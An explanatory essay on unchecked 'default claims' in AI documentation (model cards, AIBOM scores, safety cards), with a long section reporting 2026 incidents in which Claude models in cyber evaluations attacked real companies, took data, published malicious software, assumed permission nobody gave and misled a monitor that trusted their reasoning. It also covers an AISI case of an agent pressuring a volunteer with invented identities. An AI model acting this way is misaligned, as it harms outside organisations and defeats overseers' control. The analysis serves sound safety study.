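An MCP hint is a single word, so a reader can't tell from it whether anybody thought about the tool. The prose in a model card gives a reader more evidence, but templates, generators and copying can fill a card with sentences that look like the result of somebody's work.

Templates may still do more good than harm. A heading for limitations may prompt a publisher to think about them, which they might never do if they started with an empty page. There is better evidence of this benefit for practical information than for safety information.

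### Where a model card gets its text

A publisher on Hugging Face can fill in the standard model card template by hand or generate the card with software. Trainer, Hugging Face's program for training models, can produce one when training ends. The card lists the settings and test scores that Trainer recorded, and has "More information needed" under the headings for the model's description and its intended uses and limitations. This is sensible because Trainer fills in only what it recorded and clearly marks the rest as missing.

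Many publishers adapt somebody else's model, and often its card too. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) removed such cards from their sample in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* because they wanted to study original writing. Of the 1,000 popular models they started with, 231 had an English card of at least 1,000 words, and 55 of those models were modified versions of others. In one of their examples, the card for a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2 combined text about the original model with text about the compressed one.

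Test results copied from a model's card into the card for a modified version may be accurate only for the original model, because compression or further training can change how a model behaves. If the first developer tested the original for harmful answers, those results are a default claim in the new card unless somebody has repeated the tests on the modified version.

Programs that generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) add stock text of their own. In *Improve CycloneDX AIBOM Output Quality and Ensure Model Component Type*, the GitHub user ptomanRH quotes the code of one generator, which fills in several missing fields with default text.

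| Text in the record | Where it comes from | How it reads |
|---|---|---|
| "More Information Needed" | Hugging Face's template | As a blank |
| "No description available" | The generator, if the model has no description | As a blank to a person, as an answer to a program that only checks for text |
| `NOASSERTION` | The generator, if there is no copyright notice | As a blank, to anyone who knows the term |
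| `text-to-speech` | The generator, if nobody has stated the model's purpose | As a finding |
| Test results for the original model | Another publisher's card | As a finding |

The programmer may have been working with speech models when choosing `text-to-speech`, but the same line would give that purpose to a model that looks for tumours in scans. ptomanRH wants the generator to check that every required field is present and correctly formatted. That would be an improvement, but `text-to-speech` would pass the check.

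### How 97,940 records scored

To measure AIBOMs, Erfan and colleagues used a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool first appeared at a security conference in 2025, according to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025). It reads a model's page on Hugging Face, writes a record in the CycloneDX format and scores the record's completeness out of 100.

Erfan and colleagues collected data on 2,942,466 public models and ran the generator on the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They did not fill any gaps by hand because they wanted to measure the gaps.

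The score divides the fields into five categories. If category *i* is worth *Wᵢ* points and a record has *fᵢ* of its *nᵢ* fields, then

score = *P* × Σ *Wᵢ* (*fᵢ* / *nᵢ*).

*P* is a penalty factor. A record loses 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It loses 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, on top of any penalty for critical ones.

Scores averaged 54.31 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The next table converts the study's percentages for each category into points. Its last column combines the lowest level any record reached in each category.

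| Category | Points available | Average record | Lowest levels combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 20.00 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 16.35 | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 5.85 | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 6.80 | 5.0 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | 57.00 | 49.1 |
| Score | | 54.31 | 46.6 |

A 5% penalty brings the 49.1 points in the last column down to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. So a record with almost no information about a model's data, limits or risks still gets nearly half marks. It gets 20 points for the required fields, which are the name and version of the file format, a serial number and the version of the record. The generator can fill in all four without any information about the model.

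An average of 54 out of 100 therefore sounds better than it is. The average record earns 7.7 of the 53.4 points available above the floor of 46.6, or about 14%. In the model-card category, which contains nearly everything about safety, the average was 19.51%.

The score is more useful for comparing models. Every record has full marks for the required fields and almost every record has the same metadata, so scores differ mostly because of model-card fields and links. But the formula gives every field in a category the same weight. In the model-card category, naming the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into pieces, adds as much to the score as describing the model's technical limitations. The tokenizer's name appears in 61.65% of the records and the limitations appear in 16.74%.

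### A description that describes nothing

Almost every record has a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 records (0.22%) with anything beyond placeholder content.

Records seem to get points even for placeholders. In the basic facts category, the study's lowest and highest scores are 71.5% and 85.5%, which match five and six fields out of seven when points are rounded to one decimal place. Five of the fields are present in practically every record: the model's name, type, version, package address and description. The sixth is the licence, which 73.14% of records have. The category average is what we would expect if those records had six fields and the rest had five. On that reading, a record gets about 2.9 points for "description" whether the field contains a careful paragraph or a stock phrase.

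Publishers don't deserve all the blame for this. Toma and colleagues found a card for 993 of the 1,000 popular models they looked at, so widely used models usually have some text to summarise. The documentation for OWASP's *AIBOM Generator* lists an optional switch that summarises a model's description. If Erfan and colleagues ran the tool without that switch, many of the placeholders may stand in for text that was available on the model's page.

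The same doubt applies to the fields for intended use, ethical considerations and evaluation metrics, which are empty in all 97,940 records. It is much more likely that the generator missed what publishers wrote than that none of them wrote about any of these. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. A customer could still conclude from an empty field that the publisher never stated what the model was for, even though nobody made that claim.

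### A safety assessment found by text search

One field in these records is `safetyRiskAssessment`. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* defines it as the results of a general safety risk assessment, using categories from an EU method for judging product safety. A person who found the field filled in could reasonably assume that somebody had done an assessment. It is filled in for 9,555 of the records, or 9.76%.

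*Introduction to SBOM, AIBOM and Their Tools* (Li, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the generator filled its fields. Li compiled these notes with AI tools, so the details may contain mistakes. According to the notes, the generator copied some values from Hugging Face's database and others from configuration files, and Li gives both methods high confidence. For `safetyRiskAssessment`, it searched the text of the model's page for certain word patterns. Li gives this method medium confidence and says the results need validation.

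A text search can pick up sentences that merely mention risk along with real assessments. Depending on the pattern, even Hugging Face's stock advice that users should know a model's "risks, biases and limitations" could end up in the field. The true number of assessments could therefore be much lower than the 9,555 entries, or higher if publishers described their tests in words the search didn't cover.

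For some other fields, such as the model's main purpose, the early version used a default based on the model's characteristics. If it had no data, it could write a fallback value to keep the file's proper structure. Li grades the confidence in these fallbacks as "Low/None". Readers of the finished file need to see that grade next to the value.

People who run the current generator can supply some values themselves, so a name in the supplier field need not come from the model's original publisher. OWASP's documentation shows a command that makes a record for BERT, a Google model, and names the manufacturer as "Acme Corp". The command is only a usage example, and a company that has modified a model has good reason to enter its own name. Another optional switch has an AI model infer further information.

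### How to raise a score without learning anything

The score measures how many fields have something in them, not whether the content is true, specific or useful, although OWASP describes it as evaluating "how well the model is documented".

Suppose a record has 57 points before penalties and lacks exactly five important fields, so the penalty reduces its score to about 54.2. The publisher then fills in one of the five, which is worth two points. The penalty no longer applies, and the score rises to 59. That gain of 4.8 points is more than half the difference between the average record's score and the lowest score.

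A publisher who spends three months testing the model and describes every failure gains those 4.8 points. So does one who writes "This model may have limitations" and goes home. If a customer requires a score of 55, the second publisher reaches it sooner. (The numbers are invented, but the penalty is the tool's own.)

The generator is still useful. OWASP says it helps users find gaps in documentation, and it shows a publisher which fields are empty. But the total shouldn't be treated as a grade. Erfan and colleagues advise users to check the individual fields before relying on a record, and they want generators to report separately whether a field is filled and whether its content has any substance. Software can do part of this by searching for known placeholders.

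### Do templates get people to write more?

The best evidence for templates is an earlier study by Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), which reported that 42.5% of the questions users asked about models on Hugging Face would have had an answer if the publishers had followed a standard card. This suggests that publishers leave out much that they could easily have written down.

The finding assumes that publishers provide the information each heading calls for rather than just include the heading. It is also stronger evidence about practical information than about safety. Based on that work, Toma and colleagues proposed adding two sections to the standard card, one on how to use the model and one on its memory and hardware requirements. Publishers usually know these things already, and if the stated memory requirement is too low, the first user whose computer runs out will complain. But users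 are unlikely to notice if nobody tested the model for dangerous medical advice.

Publishing some kind of card is standard practice, at least for popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a card for 498 (99.6%) and "safety-specific fields" for 376 (75.2%).

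The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it seems to come from a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took their keywords from a US government list of generative AI risks. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, although programmers also use the word for the software a model runs in. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content. A card with the sentence "Synthetic data improved the model's coding capabilities" would score in three risk categories without mentioning any of those risks.

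This probably explains why documentation for 256 of the 500 models appears to cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It also helps explain the gap between the 75.2% here and the 9.76% of AIBOM records with a safety assessment. The studies cover different samples, but both used software to search for words, and neither count shows how many developers had assessed their models.

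Chae and colleagues have stronger evidence about what the safety sections contain. They report that these sections often rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone tested the model or when it failed. They also found that a model's number of downloads has almost no relation to how much its card covers. The developer's identity is a much better predictor, and cards from the same company tend to resemble one another. A house style can put either a thorough safety section or a thin one on the card of every model a company releases.

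Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 32,111 model cards in which Liang and colleagues had already found notable gaps in what publishers wrote about limitations and evaluation.

Some publishers document their models more thoroughly than others. In the AIBOM study, 49.04% of records with both a research paper and a named dataset had an entry on technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of records with neither. This may be because people who write papers have already thought about their models' limits and can copy the relevant paragraph.

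But that explanation doesn't fit one group very well. Among models with a paper and a dataset, those without a licence had an entry on limitations far more often than those with a licence, although leaving out the licence hardly suggests care.

| Models with a paper and a dataset | Number | Entry on limitations | Safety-risk entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 6,373 | 37.02% | 28.57% |
| Without a licence | 2,216 | 83.62% | 6.68% |

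A single template could produce this pattern if it had a section on limitations but no space for a licence or a risk assessment. One publisher with a long series of similar models could also produce it, as Pipeworx did in the census of MCP tools. Erfan and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the 83.62% can't be taken as a sign of unusual diligence until someone checks how many of those entries are identical.

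These studies observe cards that publishers chose to write in their own way, so they can't show whether templates cause people to write better safety sections. To test that, researchers would have to give a template to some publishers and not to others, then judge the resulting sections by their content. The existing studies support the more modest conclusion that a heading helps when the publisher already has the answer.

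### Cards written by a language model

A language model can turn scattered information into a complete card in minutes. Toma and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 48 detailed cards from Hugging Face, each written by a different organisation.

The first tool, MCTidy, reorganises an existing card. It gives a language model the old card and a standard template, with instructions to move every piece of information to the right heading and add nothing. If the old card has no information for a heading, the model must write "Not available."

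To check the results, the researchers broke each original card into a list of separate facts, typically about 69. The median new version was missing 4.5% of them. Only 1.9% of sections and subsections contained misplaced material, and the language model rarely invented anything. The model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which is now old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

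This seems the best use of a template in any of these studies. The software keeps the developer's own statements in the card and improves the document mainly by showing readers which standard questions the developer never answered.

The second tool, MCGenie, has a harder task because it writes a new card from a model's files and any research paper about it. Of the 48 cards, 26 (54.17%) were entirely correct. Among the other 22, the median card had one inaccurate section or subsection.

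Even one wrong section is a problem, because a reader doesn't know which one it is. Toma and colleagues traced most errors to speculation by the language model and to citations that didn't support the text. A false citation does more damage than a missing one because readers normally take a citation as a sign that somebody has grounds for the statement.

The tool also did worse on sections where an author has to interpret the facts, such as "Caveats and Recommendations", where its text was less similar in meaning to the human-written cards. The average similarity overall was about 0.9, on a scale where 1 means the same. But an average of 0.9 is compatible with errors in nearly half of the cards, so it can't replace checking them.

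Research papers made more difference than any other material the tool received. If a paper reports that a model performs badly on medical questions and the language model repeats this, the warning is a claim that a person made. If there is no paper and the language model writes the same warning because such warnings are common, it is a default claim that nobody made.

The test conditions were also favourable. Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long cards, whose developers had probably left more useful material than most. A company that generated cards for thousands of obscure models would often have only configuration files to work from, and these had minimal effect on the quality of the text. Publishers of obscure models would also be the most tempted to use such a tool.

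### A form that is harder to fill with stock phrases

Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" for models that anyone can download. It has spaces for the size of the test set, the date of the evaluation and who or what judged the answers, instead of a general heading such as "Risks". Another row records how the model behaved when a user hid a harmful request in a role-play. If a publisher filled these spaces with "may generate harmful content", the evasion would be obvious.

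Parts of the form would still produce ambiguous blanks. Consider three of its entries.

| Entry | Possible answers | What a blank or unticked box means |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions" | Tick or no tick | The model doesn't refuse, or nobody tested it |
| Whether users can extract the hidden instructions | Resistant, vulnerable, not tested | Nobody answered the question |
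| Whether the developer used synthetic training data | Yes, no, unknown | Nobody answered the question |

The first entry repeats the problem with two-valued storage on a page meant for people, because an empty box doesn't show whether anyone tested the model. The form partly fixes this with a later question on whether the developer evaluated the model on crisis scenarios, so a careful reader can work out what the empty box means. Offering "not tested" for every entry would be simpler. The form also lists known unknowns, including whether anyone has tested the model with tools or in other languages.

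Another weakness is the form's sample answer for direct harmful requests, "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". It shows publishers how specific to be, but if a publisher leaves it in place, a reader may mistake it for a test result. The number makes it much more convincing than "More Information Needed". A sample such as "Refuses [number]% of direct requests" would be just as clear and could not be mistaken for a finding.

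Chae and colleagues do guard against copying from one model to the next. Under their rules, a publisher who adapts a model may refer to the original's safety card but not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety evaluation after significant changes. The form also contains a ready-made statement that its results apply only to one release. Nobody has to think about this wording, but it does no harm, since it is true of every test and makes readers more careful.

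The form is voluntary, and its designers accept that developers have an incentive to present their models favourably. They suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Without such measures, a dishonest publisher can invent the size of a test set as easily as a general warning, although an auditor could at least check the number.

### When a company has to stand behind its text

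The EU's AI Act gives developers some reason to publish a model card, but less reason to put anything about safety in it. Developers of general-purpose models have to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. Many open models are exempt if their developers publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a developer can often meet this condition by publishing a model card. A card with an empty section on risks could therefore help a developer qualify for the exemption, unless the model is powerful enough for the act to class it as a systemic risk.

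California has a stricter law for a much smaller group. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

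Suppose a company uses a sample framework and keeps the sentence "We test every model for assistance with biological weapons before release" without asking its testers whether it is true. The company then publishes as its own a claim that perhaps nobody there has ever judged to be true. If the claim turned out to be false, the company would have to argue that publishing it unchecked was reasonable, which seems difficult. That requirement gives the company a good reason to find out who can vouch for each sentence before publishing.

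It doesn't cover most of the cards on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues point out that only a few models are known or expected to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that these are closed, so the public can't download them.

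## What happens when a system acts on a claim nobody checked

A person who reads a misleading model card may ask questions before acting on it, but an AI agent can act on a misleading statement immediately and keep going for hours. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had done this during its tests of how well they could break into computers.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company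 knew.

Anthropic began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

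The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. The sentence about the internet had therefore been wrong on some machines for about six months before anyone noticed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

| Claude model | Runs | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | How the run ended |
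|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, and in one run deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Its plan involved a public software registry | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
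| Internal research model | 1 | Its assigned target had shut down | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Gained control of an outside system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software to examine it. The registry removed the package in under an hour, but anyone could have installed it during that time, so the damage could easily have been worse.

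Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude might have had a way out, so this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders once it finds one.

### How the sentence turned warnings into reassurance

Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations have no internet connection, and Anthropic normally tells the model this in the prompt, so the sentence was routine. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular and acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped.

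This example is only partly a default claim. A program supplied the billing agent's `network_access: false`, while a person wrote this sentence, perhaps with good reason to think it true. In that respect it resembles an honest error. But nobody verified it for these particular machines, so Claude, like the head of security with the dashboard, received a general statement when it needed a finding about one system.

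The sentence also affected how the models interpreted what they saw. If a model has no internet access, anything it can reach must be part of the exercise, however real it looks. The models could therefore mistake evidence that the sentence was false for evidence of a very realistic simulation.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious package would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the security certificates and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

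We would expect some of this from any reader who trusted the prompt. Suppose the reader starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the connection is real, then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the chance to 17%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 80%, and a third to 99%.

Weaker evidence takes longer to correct the mistake. Designers of these exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website may be only one and a half times as likely on the real internet as in an exercise. The reader would need twelve independent details of that kind before the real internet became the more likely explanation. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, most of them after it reached the internet. The false sentence can explain why Mythos 5 began with the wrong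 idea, but it explains less well why it kept that idea for so long.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said Claude had been wrong about its surroundings, "arguably reasonably", because its prompt was wrong. By September 9, Anthropic thought the models were more at fault. It had found biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and recklessness, meaning that they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

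Anthropic also regretted that in July it had relied on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed. It had, in effect, assumed without checking that the transcripts accurately recorded the models' beliefs, much as the models had assumed that the prompt was accurate.

One of its checks was to show the results of Mythos 5's actions to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. The copies' judgments show that the model could recognise the evidence. But because they lacked the earlier context, the comparison can't separate the influence of the prompt from that of the model's commitment to its plan.

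Anthropic's reruns are more informative. Its researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, changed the evidence in front of it and let it continue. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as before. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening it that much should have made those actions clearly less common.

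When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. The false sentence therefore seems to have served Mythos 5 mainly as an excuse, which it could use as long as there was some doubt that the machine was live.

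In one test, the researchers asked the system for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% instead of stopping. Even 5% should have been enough to make it stop and ask, given what malicious software can do to a stranger's computer.

The internal research model did more to find out where it was, testing the connection at length before wrongly deciding that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, which Anthropic first presented as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in each further stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the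 chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might never have stopped.

Anthropic has not found a single cause for the biased reasoning, but Claude's training may partly explain it. Claude trains in many simulated environments, where a model that assumes "this isn't real" when it is unsure will usually be right. Anthropic suspects that its models may have picked up this bias. ToolUniverse's fallback of "read-only" has the same weakness.

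### When a second reader believes the first

A false statement can also spread from one program to another. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after a run, would have noticed the attack by Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity was permitted. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

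The monitor was supposed to be an independent check, but it relied on the reasoning of the model it was monitoring. A company could make the same mistake by having one program write a manifest and another confirm it from the first program's notes. The second program adds little unless it inspects the system itself.

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model. Anthropic thinks this may be because the research model's run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. That exception works properly only if auto mode can correctly identify exercises.

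### What outside investigators add

Most of the evidence about these runs comes from Anthropic, which built the models and has a stake in how people judge them. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Irregular's own investigation was still under way at the end of July. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR is to have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

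METR has also separately reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the risk report, without the wider access, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's account of what happened in the test environment.

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had a similar incident with Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of AISI's test. It often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies,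 though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5. These findings support Anthropic's later explanation over its first.

### Permission that nobody gave

In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the company's website as real and its users as real people, which doesn't fit the explanation that its prompt fooled it. When researchers interrupted the run at various points and asked whether it was dealing with a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said it had permission to be there 75% of the time. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

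No such arrangement existed. The prompts had never specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack, so scope was an unset field, and Opus 4.7 filled it with a permissive default. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none and had not considered the question during the attack.

In reruns that show how much this gap mattered, the researchers compared the effects of further evidence that the company was real and two kinds of notice that the model wasn't allowed in.

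| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still used the real site | Reruns in which it tried to change data, get past access controls or scan the site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Correcting the sentence about the internet would probably have made little difference to Opus 4.7, because it had already identified the site as real. Somebody needed to fill in the missing scope.

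A coding assistant can likewise mistake somebody else's choice for its user's permission. Suppose an engineer downloads a stranger's project that includes a settings file allowing assistants to run commands without asking. If the engineer's assistant loads this file along with the engineer's own preferences, it will stop asking. The project's author chose that setting and may have had good reasons for it on a different computer, but the engineer never agreed to it and may not know the file exists.

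The assistant could avoid this by accepting permissions only from settings that the engineer controls. It could still read the project's file, but would show the engineer any permission in it as a request. The file's location matters more here than its contents, because a line that records the engineer's decision in their own settings can be a default in a downloaded project, making a claim about the engineer's wishes that the engineer never made.

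### Instructions instead of descriptions

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced new rules for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic also follows these rules internally. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, they should also have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution.

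The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, a difference that matters when somebody has made a mistake.

| Wording | If the machine is sealed off | If the machine is connected |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have internet access" | True | False, and implies that whatever the model reaches is part of the exercise |
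| "You should not access the internet" | Has no practical effect | Still tells the model what to do |

A misconfigured machine can't make an instruction false, but a model could still get around the instruction by treating the real internet as a simulation. A list of permitted systems is safer because a model can follow it without working out what is real.

A clear instruction can become less effective within a few turns. Anthropic repeated the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three.

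These reruns began after the model had already started to go wrong. An instruction at the beginning might work better, because it could prevent the model from forming the plan. But that instruction would be more than a thousand actions old by the time Mythos 5 published its package, and the reminder's effect had halved after two actions. Relying on wording alone would be unwise for a run that lasts ten hours or more.

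The rule about solvable exercises addresses another cause. Three of the four models had lost access to their target or couldn't get the flag from it. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up but couldn't, because a misconfiguration had disabled the command for ending the task. It tried seven more times during the run. When researchers offered the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Later in the run, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

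Anthropic now also uses a program that monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This helps even when everyone involved believes the machine is sealed off.

### The false sentence or the open connection?

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated from the internet as intended. The effect of the false sentence in the prompt is harder to assess, because not all the models relied on it and nobody can rerun the original tests on the live internet with an accurate prompt.

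AISI's incident is a rough comparison, because its testers deliberately connected the agents to the internet to let them download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

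Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs even though the internet connection was intentional. An error in some prompts made the exercise appear impossible within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. This behaviour clearly doesn't require a false statement about internet access. The two organisations used different exercises, however, so the 21% can't be applied to Anthropic's tests.

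Dividing the blame into percentages also makes little sense. Let *c* be the probability that a machine is connected by mistake, and *a* the probability that a model on a connected machine attacks an outsider. The probability of an incident is *ca*. Checking the connection reduces *c*, while an accurate prompt and better training reduce *a*. Reducing either to zero would prevent every incident, so by that measure each factor is responsible for all of them.

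The formula helps compare remedies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of machines are connected by mistake, and that a model on such a machine attacks an outsider 20% of the time when given the false sentence and 5% of the time when given clear limits. Suppose also that a check before each test catches 95% of the mistaken connections.

| Expected incidents per 1,000 tests | False sentence | Clear limits |
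|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the connection | 4 | 1 |
| Somebody checks before every test | 0.2 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, the check is more effective than the better prompt, and it works equally well on a model that ignores instructions. It would also have shown that the sentence was false, since the tester would have found the machine online. The false sentence and the open connection were in this sense one failure, because people who are sure a machine is offline have little reason to test it or monitor what it sends out.

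A technical barrier can also fail. OpenAI's models got out of their sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Some tests also need the internet, so *c* is 1 and the only remaining safeguards are the model's behaviour and the monitoring. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For a test that stays online, this means limiting which outside systems the agent can reach, because telling the agent in a prompt to avoid them doesn't block its access.

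## How to make an unfilled field stop the process

A connection test before every run would have kept Anthropic's tests off machines that were online by mistake. Most fields in a safety record can't be checked this way, because no program can probe a machine to learn whether the evaluators finished their work. The record itself has to *fail loudly*, which means that a missing required judgment stops the process with a clear error instead of letting it continue with a substitute.

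Here again is the billing agent's manifest, as the generator wrote it:

```
network_access: false
evaluations_complete: true
known_limitations: []
approved_by: safety-team
```

In fact, the agent can search the web, nobody has started its refund tests or looked for its limitations, and the safety team has never heard of it. Repairing the file takes several steps because no single measure prevents all four causes of default claims: reading, file creation, copying and misread blanks.

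### Keep a blank as a blank

If the engineer deletes the `network_access` line, the file no longer states a value nobody chose. But the program behind the dashboard still reads the missing field as `false`, so the field needs a type that can also hold "unset".

```
file     (no network_access line)
rule     a missing answer stays missing when a program reads the file
message  billing-agent: network_access is unset, no status to show
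```

This change only addresses default claims that arise when the file is read. The other three lines are still in the file. Programmers also have more work to do, because every program that uses the field now has to handle a third case.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's C# kit, a hint can be `null`, and Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations* shows the same design in PHP. According to Docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations*, version 0.8.6 of the Rust library tower-mcp instead stores the hints as plain true/false values and documents MCP's cautious defaults for them. A client built on it can treat an undeclared tool carefully, but it can't show the user whether the publisher called the tool destructive or left the hint blank.

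The shortcut can also go wrong. Another Rust library, smg-mcp, converts three-valued hints to plain true/false ones because the three-valued kind needs "unwrapping everywhere", according to a comment in Docs.rs' *smg-mcp 2.2.0*. The programmers chose a cautious value for each missing hint. But if a server sends a tool with no set of annotations at all, the code uses Rust's own default, which sets every true/false value to false. The results for a tool that nobody has marked read-only are as follows.

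| What the server sends | What smg-mcp stores | Does the tool need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true` | Destructive | Yes |
| `destructiveHint: false` | Not destructive | No |
| A set of annotations without this hint | Destructive | Yes |
| No annotations | Not destructive | No |

The last row shows the opposite of what the programmers intended. Their tests cover a set of four blank hints but not the case where the whole set is missing. Another part of the program may still stop such a call, and a later version may have fixed the function. But the case isn't rare, since a quarter of the tools in the MCP census had no hints.

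A third Rust program, brontes, keeps unset, true and false separate throughout. Docs.rs' *brontes 0.1.0* explains that this avoids a problem in ophis, the program brontes follows, where a deliberate `false` sometimes vanishes from the output because the language Go treats `false` as the empty value. A publisher who had checked a tool and marked it "not destructive" could then end up with a blank, which clients treat as a warning.

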